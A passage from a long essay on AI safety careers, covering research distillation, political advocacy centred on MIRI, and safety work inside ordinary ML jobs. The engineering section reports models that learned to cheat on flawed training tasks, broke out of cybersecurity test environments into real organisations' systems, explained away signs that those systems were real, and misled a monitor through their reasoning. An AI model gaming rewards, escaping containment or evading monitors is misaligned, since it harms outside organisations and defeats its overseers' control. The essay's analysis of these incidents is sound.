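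The history of inner alignment supports this. Hubinger and colleagues explained ideas already in circulation, but they also supplied the definitions that later work used, which most people would call research. Even Harth's much simpler version revealed an unsolved problem.

If the objection is right, explaining research is more valuable, but there is less room for people who specialize in it. *Research Debt* warns that a field can't leave distillation to less skilled people. Someone who understands a theory well enough to transform it could perhaps extend it, and if a field has few such people, that may be a better use of their time. A mathematician in the discussion of Wentworth's call also worried that researchers will explain their own work less if they expect someone else to do it.

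Many people can understand an argument without being able to come up with new ideas. There may be many who would make mediocre alignment researchers but good teachers of alignment. Wentworth's adjunct role suits them best, because the researcher they work with can catch their mistakes. Harth's post is also encouraging, since it helped many readers even though Harth hadn't invented any of the theory. But the weak distillations of 2022 suggest that people who both understand the research and write well are also fairly rare.

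### Whether language models can do it now

When Wentworth's call appeared, a reader asked when large language models would be able to distil research. They can now produce a readable summary of almost any paper in seconds and answer questions about it. Answering questions may matter more. Explaining something in writing is harder than teaching it in person, because a teacher can notice where a student is lost. Until recently, though, every student who wanted that kind of teaching needed a knowledgeable human.

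Experiments suggest that AI-written summaries are easy to understand. In *From Complexity to Clarity*, David Markowitz (2024) compared the short plain-language statements that accompany papers in a leading American science journal with simpler versions written by GPT-4. Participants understood the science better after reading GPT-4's versions.

The evidence on accuracy is worse. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to find conclusions broader than the evidence allowed. A summary might turn "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". Three of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high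 in the models' summaries as in those written by humans. Asking for accuracy didn't solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

Press staff at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, spent a year testing ChatGPT on 64 papers. They rated whether its summaries could pass among their own, and the average score was about 2.3 out of 5. They complained that ChatGPT overstated results and confused correlation with causation. They may have been harsh, since they were rating a possible replacement for themselves.

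All the models in these studies are now old. Current ones are far more capable and may not overgeneralise at the same rate, but the problem may remain, since newer models did worse in Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison. Overbroad conclusions are a particular problem in alignment. If a summary turns "this method caught deception in one model under test conditions" into "this method catches deception", someone might deploy a system because of it.

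Language models also change the break-even calculation. If a reader with a chatbot can get through the original paper fairly easily, a human explanation might save them only one hour instead of four. The distiller in the example would then need 200 readers to break even instead of 50, which weakens the case for writing routine summaries of published papers. But distillers can use the same tools, so their own hours may fall as well.

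A chatbot given only a paper can't recover a reason that the author never wrote down. One distiller thought that many of the most valuable distillations would come from talking to researchers and recording what they are too busy to write. An adjunct who spends every week with a research team can therefore offer explanations that a summary of the team's papers would leave out.

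## The case for people who persuade the public and lawmakers

An official who understands a piece of research may still do nothing with it, because acting would cost money or annoy a powerful company. People who favour advocacy think this reluctance is now the main obstacle in AI safety. They argue that researchers already have useful proposals, such as independent tests of new models before release, but that the field lacks political will, meaning enough people in power who want these measures and will accept the expense and opposition.

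Some advocates put the argument as a multiplication. If Q is the quality of the field's policy ideas and P is the power of its advocacy, the effect on policy is roughly

Q × P

Raising Q by one unit adds P, so if almost nobody is promoting the ideas, even an excellent new idea adds almost nothing. But if nobody knows how to make a powerful system safe, Q is small and extra campaigners add little, which is roughly what people who put direct research first believe.

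Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks possible futures by how hard the world tries to reduce that risk. Under Plan A, a strong international agreement gives researchers about ten years to work on safety before AI becomes too powerful. Under Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety. Plan D is close to the present situation, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to add safety measures. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of a takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He now expects a smaller reduction.

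No advocate can choose Plan A, but if a campaign made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, Greenblatt's original figures would imply that it cut the risk of takeover by 0.38 points, a very large effect for one campaign. The figures are one person's guesses, and they also support research, since much of Plan A's benefit comes from giving researchers time. *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, another version of the same essay, discloses that its author runs a think tank that does this kind of work and tells readers to "discount accordingly".

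### How an advocate gets a decision

80,000 Hours makes the practical case for advocacy in its career review. Papers don't guarantee that the right people will act, because decisions depend heavily on whom a decision maker trusts. One expert told its researchers, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." The expert thought hardly anyone would read the fifty pages except a few staff ready to work out the details. A paper is therefore most useful after somebody has persuaded a politician to want a law.

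An advocate begins with a particular decision and finds out who makes it. When OpenAI wanted to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, were among those with real power over the plan. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a small group of lawyers, briefed them and helped organise a public letter explaining which safeguards the change would remove. Encode AI, a youth-led campaign group, also briefed them and filed a brief in court. The attorneys general eventually required several safeguards, but they were already investigating, so it is hard to know how much the advocates contributed.

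The next step is to find out whom the decision maker listens to. A legislator hears from voters, party leaders, donors and campaign groups, while a company's managers care about employees, investors and customers. A senator who worries about children online may trust a parents' group far more than an AI researcher, so an advocate might spend a month winning over the parents' group before asking the senator for anything. In 2025, child safety campaigners, artists, state officials and AI safety groups together defeated a proposed federal ban on state AI rules, though few of them were thinking about extinction.

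Finally, the advocate makes a specific request, such as asking a lawmaker to co-sponsor a bill or change the wording of one clause, because a lawmaker who hears only that AI is dangerous can agree without doing anything. The advocate must also be able to explain why the decision maker would want to grant the request.

80,000 Hours also argues that this is a good time for such work, because opinion is unsettled. In one poll it cites, 51% of American voters trusted neither party on AI, while 19% trusted the Democrats and 18% the Republicans. In another, 39% expected AI to be good for society and 33% bad. People who haven't made up their minds are easier to persuade, although AI companies can persuade them too.

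Politicians may be less open than these polls suggest. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argues that officials in 2023 wanted a clever expert to explain the new technology, but have since heard the main arguments and often consider themselves experts. Advisers once only had to be informative, but now they need "alliances and political capital". This makes it harder for researchers to advocate effectively in their spare time, and makes people with years of experience in politics more valuable.

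### How a research institute turned to persuasion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known organisation to have turned to advocacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and they first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and in 2017 it began a programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

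In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, chief executive Malo Bourgon wrote that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but that the events of 2023 had made it more hopeful about persuasion. That March, Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, the article led to questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind then joined hundreds of others in signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to succeed than any other plan he knew of.

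Lisa Thiergart, one of his colleagues, dissented in a footnote to the same document because she thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning. She saw a lack of technical argument aimed at regulators, government scientists and decision makers inside the companies, rather than philosophical argument aimed at the public. A reader objected that only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their failure didn't show much. For comparison, physicists had searched for the ether for decades before Einstein showed they didn't need it. MIRI's reasons are therefore strongest for people who share its pessimism about alignment and don't expect researchers to succeed within ten years.

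MIRI began 2024 with two people in communications. An outside site's summary of *MIRI Newsletter 125* puts the team at thirteen by March 2026. Its largest project was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. MIRI (2025) told its donors that the book became a bestseller but cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. For 2026, MIRI budgeted about $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Its research is now mostly on policy, though it still supports a small amount of alignment work.

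MIRI's policy researchers, the Technical Governance Team, published an example of an international agreement in November 2025. It would limit the amount of computation used to train AI and restrict some kinds of research. Countries would sign only if they could check that others were complying, so the team also studies how inspectors could monitor the specialised chips used to train large models. This work gives MIRI's spokespeople a specific answer when politicians ask what they want.

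In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a daily news service, and published an article in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, that called on the American government to lead a global halt. MIRI also asks supporters to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same. Two years earlier it had planned to leave protests to other groups.

### Blunt warnings or achievable rules

Advocates disagree about how much of their worry to share. MIRI's (2024) communications strategy aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its staff had heard plenty of advice to be more diplomatic and stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss in politics without sounding extreme. MIRI rejected this advice, writing that it wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it.

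MIRI gave three reasons for being blunt. First, many other groups were already making moderate arguments, often while privately agreeing with MIRI, and few were being candid. Second, audiences are "numb to politics as usual" and notice when someone is managing them. Third, and most importantly, a worldwide shutdown is such a large request that "nothing but the full unvarnished message will motivate the action that is required". Politicians normally trade concessions, and MIRI expected this to weaken any ordinary safety bill until it was useless. It thought politicians would refuse to compromise only if they understood that their own children would die. MIRI accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings, but hoped to keep a reputation for honesty.

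Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, described bluntness as a bet that the public is sick of language tested on focus groups and might respond to a clear case. Campaigners who favour bluntness also think that groups that moderate their message often end up not mentioning the risk. One describes about ten civil-society groups that privately believed in the risk of extinction but signed a joint document that named no risks. A group that hides its main concern gives politicians no particular reason to contact it in an emergency.

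Moderates reply that a true message can still be a bad way to begin. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that extinction is "the wrong frame for building the public pressure that shifts political will". To get people to write letters or change their vote, it argues, "you have to meet them where they are" and start with something that already matters to them. It doesn't object to raising extinction with politicians, and praises ControlAI, which used that message to gain the support of more than 100 British lawmakers. A politician in a 45-minute meeting has time to ask why anyone would believe such a thing, but somebody scrolling past an advertisement doesn't.

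According to Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, advocates can try to make politicians care more about AI safety, or they can accept the present level of interest and design policies that reduce the risk and also "genuinely serve other political or policy goals". For example, a rule that companies must protect their models from theft would appeal to a minister worried about foreign spies and also make it harder for terrorists to obtain a dangerous model. 80,000 Hours likewise looks for people who can accept slow progress and work with those who disagree with them. The moderates' favourite example is California's SB 53, which became law in 2025 after the governor vetoed a more ambitious bill.

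Much of this dispute is about how much good an achievable rule would do, and people with similar estimates of the danger can disagree about that. If only a worldwide halt can prevent extinction, a law that makes companies publish their safety plans is worth very little, and two years spent campaigning for it are wasted. If partial measures can lower the risk, such a law may help a bit and make the next one easier to pass.

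They also disagree about how the two kinds of campaign affect each other. A group that demands a global ban may make a testing requirement look reasonable, or it may lead politicians to dismiss everyone who mentions AI risk. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect and have found cases of both. 80,000 Hours points out that most movements use both insiders who negotiate and outsiders who try to change what is politically possible. That seems sensible, but it is little help to someone deciding what to tell a senator.

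MIRI is more willing to compromise in practice than its slogans suggest. Alongside the shutdown, it asks for an "off switch", the laws and technical controls that would let governments halt AI development later. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that AI StopWatch also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will listen to its views on extinction. That is close to what the moderates recommend.

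The range of achievable rules can also change quickly. According to MIRI's message to its supporters, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it favoured the world having the ability to slow or pause work on the most advanced models, which is close to MIRI's off switch. Anthropic had its own reasons for worry, so this is weak evidence that blunt campaigning works. But an advocate who refused to discuss a pause in 2024, believing that no company would ever support one, would have been wrong within about two years.

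### Whether warnings speed AI up

Some critics think that warnings about AI also advertise it. Saying that AI could end the world implies that it could be the most powerful technology ever made, and some listeners will want to build it. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI scientist, complains in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* about companies that spread alarm to promote the power of their own technology. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them.

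The best evidence for this objection comes from OpenAI's founders. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). Altman credited him with getting many of them interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing a critic, but what the founders wrote earlier fits his account. In 2014 Elon Musk, another founder, recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a long warning about AI, and suggested that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In early 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he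 told Musk in writing that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

Altman and Musk heard the warnings, believed them, and responded by starting a company that sped up the AI race. Advocates can reply, probably correctly, that Google had already bought DeepMind by then and that somebody would have built large language models anyway. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT plainly hurried its rivals, and a delay of even two or three years would have been valuable.

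A better reply is that both the message and the audience have changed. Early warnings reached a few rich and technically ambitious people and left open the possibility that the right team could build a safe superintelligence and do enormous good with it. That possibility would encourage anyone who thinks their own team is the right one. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers no such encouragement, because on that view the winner of the race dies too. And by 2026 the companies were advertising AI's power so heavily that campaigners could hardly add to the publicity.

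The objection still has some force when the audience is a government. A defence minister who hears that superintelligence would overpower any army may start a national project to get it before a rival does. The advocate has to convince the minister that nobody could control such a system, which is harder to get across than how powerful it would be. A minister who remembers only the point about power could do more harm than one who was never briefed.

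### Whether campaigns polarise opinion

Another fear is that loud campaigns will make AI safety one political party's cause, so that the other party opposes it on principle. The usual example is climate change, where American voters' views came to follow their party closely. A safety law that only one party supports may be repealed after the next election.

So far the blunt campaigners have found allies on both the left and the right. The actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, both praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, held a public forum on the existential threat from AI in April 2026, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to test advanced models for severe risks. Famous supporters are poor evidence of what ordinary voters think, because the campaigners sought them out,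 but they make it harder for either party to dismiss the subject as the other's obsession.

Opinion can also divide along lines other than party. MIRI reported that journalists' reactions to the book were often polarised, with some calling it a must-read and others dismissing it. MIRI would probably accept that result, since it needs some people to care a great deal. A moderate trying to hold together a coalition of parents, artists and security officials has much more to lose from such a split.

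### Whether persuaders claim more than they know

A campaign has to be short, and the evidence about AI risk is complicated. MIRI's campaign *Do not accept*, launched in November 2026 with a film meant for cinemas, shows how simplifying it can go wrong. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that the film relied on viewers' horror at human extinction and never explained what superintelligence was or why it would threaten anyone. Most people already think extinction would be bad, rcc argued, but they need a reason to connect it with AI. Another reader replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard the idea that AI might kill everyone.

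The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, gives more evidence, of uneven quality. It says AI systems are "already escaping our control" and cites an OpenAI test in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board, and around 700 joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. The test supports this alarming claim fairly well. The website also says the companies don't understand how their systems work, and quotes the AI researcher Noam Shazeer, who attributed the success of some network designs to "divine benevolence". Shazeer wrote this as a joke at the end of a 2020 paper about small changes to one component of a network. The trouble interpretability researchers have had shows that the general claim is mostly right, but the website doesn't make clear how narrow Shazeer's remark was.

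Some critics reject the basic argument. The AAUP-NC Critical AI Policy Project's *We Can Totally Just Unplug It, and Also We Should* (2026) objects that Soares's public case depends on a single quality called general intelligence, which the author regards as an unrigorous fiction left over from IQ testing. This objection seems weaker than the complaint about the film, because an AI system very good at hacking, persuasion and planning could be dangerous whether or not one quality explained all three.

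MIRI responds that an advertisement is only the beginning. Its strategy distinguishes "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, from "rock" content, such as books and websites, which stays useful for years. Somebody who hears a short warning can look up the longer argument, and the book has a large online supplement for readers who want to check the details. MIRI also tries to hire only writers who restrict themselves to valid arguments, and it keeps talking to technical audiences because they will hold it to a high standard. This helps people who follow the links, but most people who see a film in a cinema won't follow them.

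MIRI's certainty is harder to defend than its brevity. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Hubinger, who also takes the danger very seriously, gave a figure of more than 10% for the same period. Either probability would justify drastic action, but they differ, and a listener who hears only from MIRI won't learn how much experts disagree. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy feared that if alignment research then seemed to make progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Someone replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

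Moderates have a similar problem, because they can mislead by leaving things out. An advocate who fears extinction but talks to a senator only about Chinese spies may never say anything false. If the senator later learns about that fear, the advocate loses the trust the work depends on. And if the worry about spies fades, the senator has no other reason to keep supporting the bill.

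## The case for engineers who shape safety from ordinary machine-learning jobs

If a law requires companies to test their AI models, an engineer at each company will decide what the test consists of. They will pick the tasks, set the passing score, and decide whether anyone investigates strange results. People who recommend ordinary machine-learning jobs think that much of AI safety depends on choices like these, and that most of the people who make them don't have "safety" in their job titles.

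AI developers outnumber technical safety researchers by hundreds to one, so even if each developer makes only a few decisions a year that affect safety, together they make far more such decisions than the researchers do. Developers can also waste a researcher's work by leaving a good safety method switched off. 80,000 Hours tells staff at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It encourages people elsewhere in technology and security to consider how their work could affect how others build or use AI.

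In *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), an interview study of 40 developers, participants had some authority to step in for ethical reasons but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) gives the example of a team whose manager asks it to keep birds off some property. The team picks the method, and some methods would hurt the birds. The paper advises engineers to concentrate on choices of this kind, where they can influence the result.

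### Everyday decisions inside an AI company

Frontier models now learn partly from large collections of automatically scored practice tasks, called environments. A coding environment might give the model a broken program and reward it when the program passes some checks. If the checks are sloppy, the model can earn the reward without fixing the program, and it may learn to cheat.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how hard it is to keep such faults out. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its staff could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, during which staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and ways to cheat. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

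To test the effects of such tasks, researchers at the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. Anthropic's ordinary models didn't go nearly as far in the same simulations. The training concentrated these flawed tasks, so the experiment exaggerates the effect of any one of them. Still, a reviewer who dismissed a correct warning was making a decision about alignment, though it probably felt like routine work.

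Messy code caused another problem. Developers try not to reward or punish a model's written reasoning, because the model might learn to hide what it is really doing. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or punished this reasoning in a fraction of its training runs because of several configuration mistakes.

Practitioners also help to set release thresholds, the results a system must reach before it can move to the next stage. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, found that leading firms were building risk thresholds into both product development and purchasing. If a model passes on average but does badly for one group of users, or passes only on the third attempt, an engineer may be the first to decide whether it has met the threshold. Engineers sometimes have to undo training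 as well. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training had begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught it to do this.

Decisions about access determine how much damage a misbehaving model or a thief can do. That spring, Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data or to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. To make these changes, it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

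Nobody can investigate what a system did last January unless someone decided to keep the logs. Incident reports then let other people learn from what went wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes ordinary mistakes. Some requests went to the wrong servers, and a faulty setting on other servers corrupted the model's output. On Amazon's cloud service, the misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of requests to one model, but a user who reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again. A model that did well in testing can therefore behave differently for some users because of how somebody set up a server.

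### Engineers at companies that use AI

Most practitioners don't work at frontier companies. An engineer at a hospital or insurer often starts with a model someone else trained. They may help choose the model and its supplier, then decide what data to give it, what it may do without approval, and when a person should take over.

Some of these choices look purely technical. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer whose employer wanted insurance assessment software to round down the map coordinates of properties. The engineer realised that this would deny some people certain kinds of insurance. In another case, a manager wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, although most had installed it on their own phones.

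Designing a test is hard for these engineers because a check made for one product may be nearly useless for another. Many standard toolkits suit systems that sort people into categories, such as good and bad credit risks. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners who built chatbots had trouble using these toolkits to assess false answers or emotional manipulation. Well-meaning practitioners also make mistakes when they lack knowledge. In one of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, people who worried that a model would treat men and women differently removed sex from the data. This often fails because other details in the data may reveal a person's sex. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then tried to use the results to show that their model was fair.

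Buyers also have some power over sellers. Deng and colleagues report that teams put more effort into explaining how their systems worked once customers showed they wanted explanations. An engineer at a large bank who won't approve a model without proper test results may therefore improve the product for the supplier's other customers. A small firm will have much less effect, and startups often struggle to find time for such checks.

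Few mistakes by an insurer or a shop could cause the kind of catastrophe that most worries people in AI safety. Engineers' work at such companies is more relevant to that risk when the company lets an AI system act on its own, because the engineers then decide which other systems the AI can reach.

### A configuration error in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic made this kind of mistake in 2026. Before releasing a model, the company tests how well the model can break into computers, to learn what safeguards it needs. In a typical exercise, the model has to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built some of these exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models could reach the internet. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment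 of four incidents, across seven test runs, in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest was in January, and neither company noticed the error until July.

Preventing this would have required no new science. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first public account, lists several checks that would have helped. The two companies could have tried every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs during the runs, or read more of the transcripts afterwards. Smaller oversights also contributed. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, which a quick search could have found. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

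Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Some simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows why more layers help. Suppose that any one check misses one faulty setup in ten. If three checks are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. But if three engineers all trust the same document, which wrongly says that the machines are offline, their three checks are hardly better than one.

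Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it tested an automated monitor on the records of the most serious incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it also read the model's reasoning, which contained repeated claims that everything was a simulation. When staff removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Whoever chooses a monitor's input can therefore make it many times more or less sensitive.

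The company's new rules for testing partners are mostly good practice. Partners must check the network before every evaluation, confirm that each exercise can be completed, and run a monitor that can stop it. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the setup, which could turn out to be false.

The investigation also depended on careful engineering. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic began searching its own records and halted all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents. But the search covered about 141,000 runs and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the fourth incident in August while gathering files for METR, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

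In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had acted recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real. Researchers replayed parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was on the real internet. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

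People who put direct research first can fairly point to that result. A properly sealed test would have contained the model without making it behave any better. OpenAI's case is also less encouraging for careful engineers, since its models got out through a previously unknown flaw. But Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as planned. Engineers already knew how to keep a test offline, while the company still can't fully explain why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did.

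Some of the people involved probably did have safety in their job descriptions, since these were safety tests. But any competent network engineer could have caught the error.

### How practice spreads between firms

One company's safety practices can spread to its competitors. In 2023 Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, which set out the dangerous abilities it would test its models for and the safeguards it would need before going further with a model that had them. Within about a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had produced similar policies, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), Anthropic's policy "seems to have influenced" the other two.

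That wording is suitably cautious, because the main evidence is the order of events. The British government also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit that autumn, so the companies may partly have been answering the same request. Still, no law required any of the three documents, and copying a rival's policy is much easier than writing the first one. Such policies also need a lot of engineering. Senior managers approve them, but someone has to build the test for each dangerous ability and decide what result should trigger the safeguards.

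Firms can also copy a weakened policy. A rival that imitated Anthropic's first version has just as good an excuse to imitate the later one, which dropped the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally.

Suppliers spread both mistakes and corrections among their clients. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the Anthropic incidents "a problem in the evaluation supply chain" and cites the site's earlier report of breaches at three AI companies that involved a single vendor. Anthropic now requires every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to its new rules. A testing firm that improves its setup for one client will probably use the improved setup for its other clients.

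Practice also spreads through tools that engineers publish. Microsoft, IBM and Google all released free software for finding unfair patterns in a model's decisions. Studies from before 2022 mostly found that practitioners didn't know these toolkits well, but studies from 2023 onwards describe people who use them in their daily work and adapt them to their own products. Practitioners have also said that a design guide from Google helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked. An engineer who writes a good tool can therefore affect many firms they never work for, as the inventors of RLHF did, though it may take several years.

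### What happens when practitioners raise concerns

An engineer can fix many things without asking anyone, but some changes need a manager's agreement. Most of the research on what happens when engineers seek that agreement concerns "responsible AI", a term that covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. This research deals mainly with unfair or intrusive software, so it is only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk.

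The early findings are discouraging. Deng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bogdana Rakova and colleagues among those that found practitioners in insecure posts with no coherent company policy to rely on. A year later, Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people about their ethical concerns with software and interviewed 21 of them. They found that the outcome of a concern depended heavily on how much of the company's plans it called into question.

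Bugs were the easiest problems to get fixed. One engineer reported a problem with a safety simulation for construction cranes, and because there had been several well-known crane accidents, the company investigated at once and found a data-entry error. Deliberate company choices were harder to change. An engineer who suggested making a virtual-reality product usable with one hand was told that "nobody asked for it". Someone at a payday lender thought there was no point in objecting, since his objection was to the whole business. He said that if he threatened to leave, the founders would answer, "Alright, leave, I guess."

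Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their study can't show how common such experiences are. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people but got only 25 interviews, mostly with current or former members of responsible AI teams at technology companies. Many others declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. Interviewees found product teams generally happy to help, at least in principle.

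These companies prioritised launching products, so concerns that might delay a launch often went unaddressed. They rewarded staff for measurable results, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that people had used to get things done. Without a formal process to support them, individuals took a considerable personal risk when they spoke up, and those from marginalised backgrounds suffered most. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the company never carried out.

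More recent work describes improvement. In one study in the 2026 review, 26 practitioners interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Companies have created specialist posts, and tests that used to depend on one enthusiast have become routine in some places. But more than 120 of the 161 studies, including some from 2025, still reported that companies put building and releasing products ahead of this work.

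The review has some weaknesses. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. About two-thirds of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. An engineer's memory of an argument with a manager can't establish that the argument made the product safer.

Two other recent sources suggest that frustration remains common. For a doctoral thesis, *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners, who described how deadlines, budgets and vague policies gradually weakened their intention to design responsibly. Several wanted firmer support from outside regulation. Nine people can't represent an industry, but researchers in Oslo surveyed 421 software developers and found that more than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company,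 according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Regret is a fairly broad measure, since a developer may feel it without having tried to change anything.

### What gives a practitioner influence

Control of a release step is probably the most useful power an engineer can have. Ali and colleagues found that companies organised their work around launches. An engineer whose approval is required can hold a launch until the team persuades them it should go ahead, rather than having to persuade a busy team to accept a delay. Anthropic gave its reviewers similar power after the April freeze, when it required every repaired environment to pass a new review before anyone could train on it. Reviewers can still be careless or give in to pressure, as the wrongly dismissed warnings show.

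A measurable goal helps because it makes safety work count when managers assess performance. Some companies now include good documentation in their staff's targets, and Deng and colleagues report that this kept people doing this tedious work. They also report a common worry that such work turns into box-ticking. Staff can easily meet a target of "complete the safety form" without making anything safer, so a target's value depends largely on whether the engineer who sets it knows what a useful test would look like.

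How much time engineers get for safety work depends on management support. No individual engineer could have frozen Anthropic's training environments for a month or moved 150 colleagues to other work. When managers are reluctant, practitioners have had some success citing customer demand or regulations, including ones not yet in force. They also argue that safer products will be more profitable in the long run, but several studies found that this argument tends to produce superficial changes.

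Seniority seems to help less than one might expect. Respondents to Widder and colleagues' survey had been writing code for an average of 17 years, and the researchers concluded that even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't get their concerns resolved. Personal circumstances also limited how far engineers could push. Someone with savings can risk an argument with the boss more easily than someone whose right to stay in the country depends on the job.

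Critics think this approach expects too much of individuals. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that engineers "typically have little power to shift corporate strategy", whatever their intentions. Executives can keep them from learning the full purpose of a project, and those who protest often resign or lose their jobs while the company carries on.

This criticism is convincing about strategy but much less so about execution. Anthropic wanted its tests to be offline and the crane company wanted accurate simulations, so a careful engineer would have helped either employer do what it already intended. Much safety work is like this, and an ordinary employee can make a real difference to it if the next candidate would have been less careful. Stopping a company from building something it has decided to build is much harder for an engineer. 80,000 Hours accordingly advises that the hope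 of influencing a frontier company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there.

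## The case against taking jobs at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies employ most of their engineers to make their models more powerful, although an engineer there may also do safety work, such as stopping a test from reaching the internet. Critics of these jobs think that making models more powerful does more harm than an employee's influence can offset.

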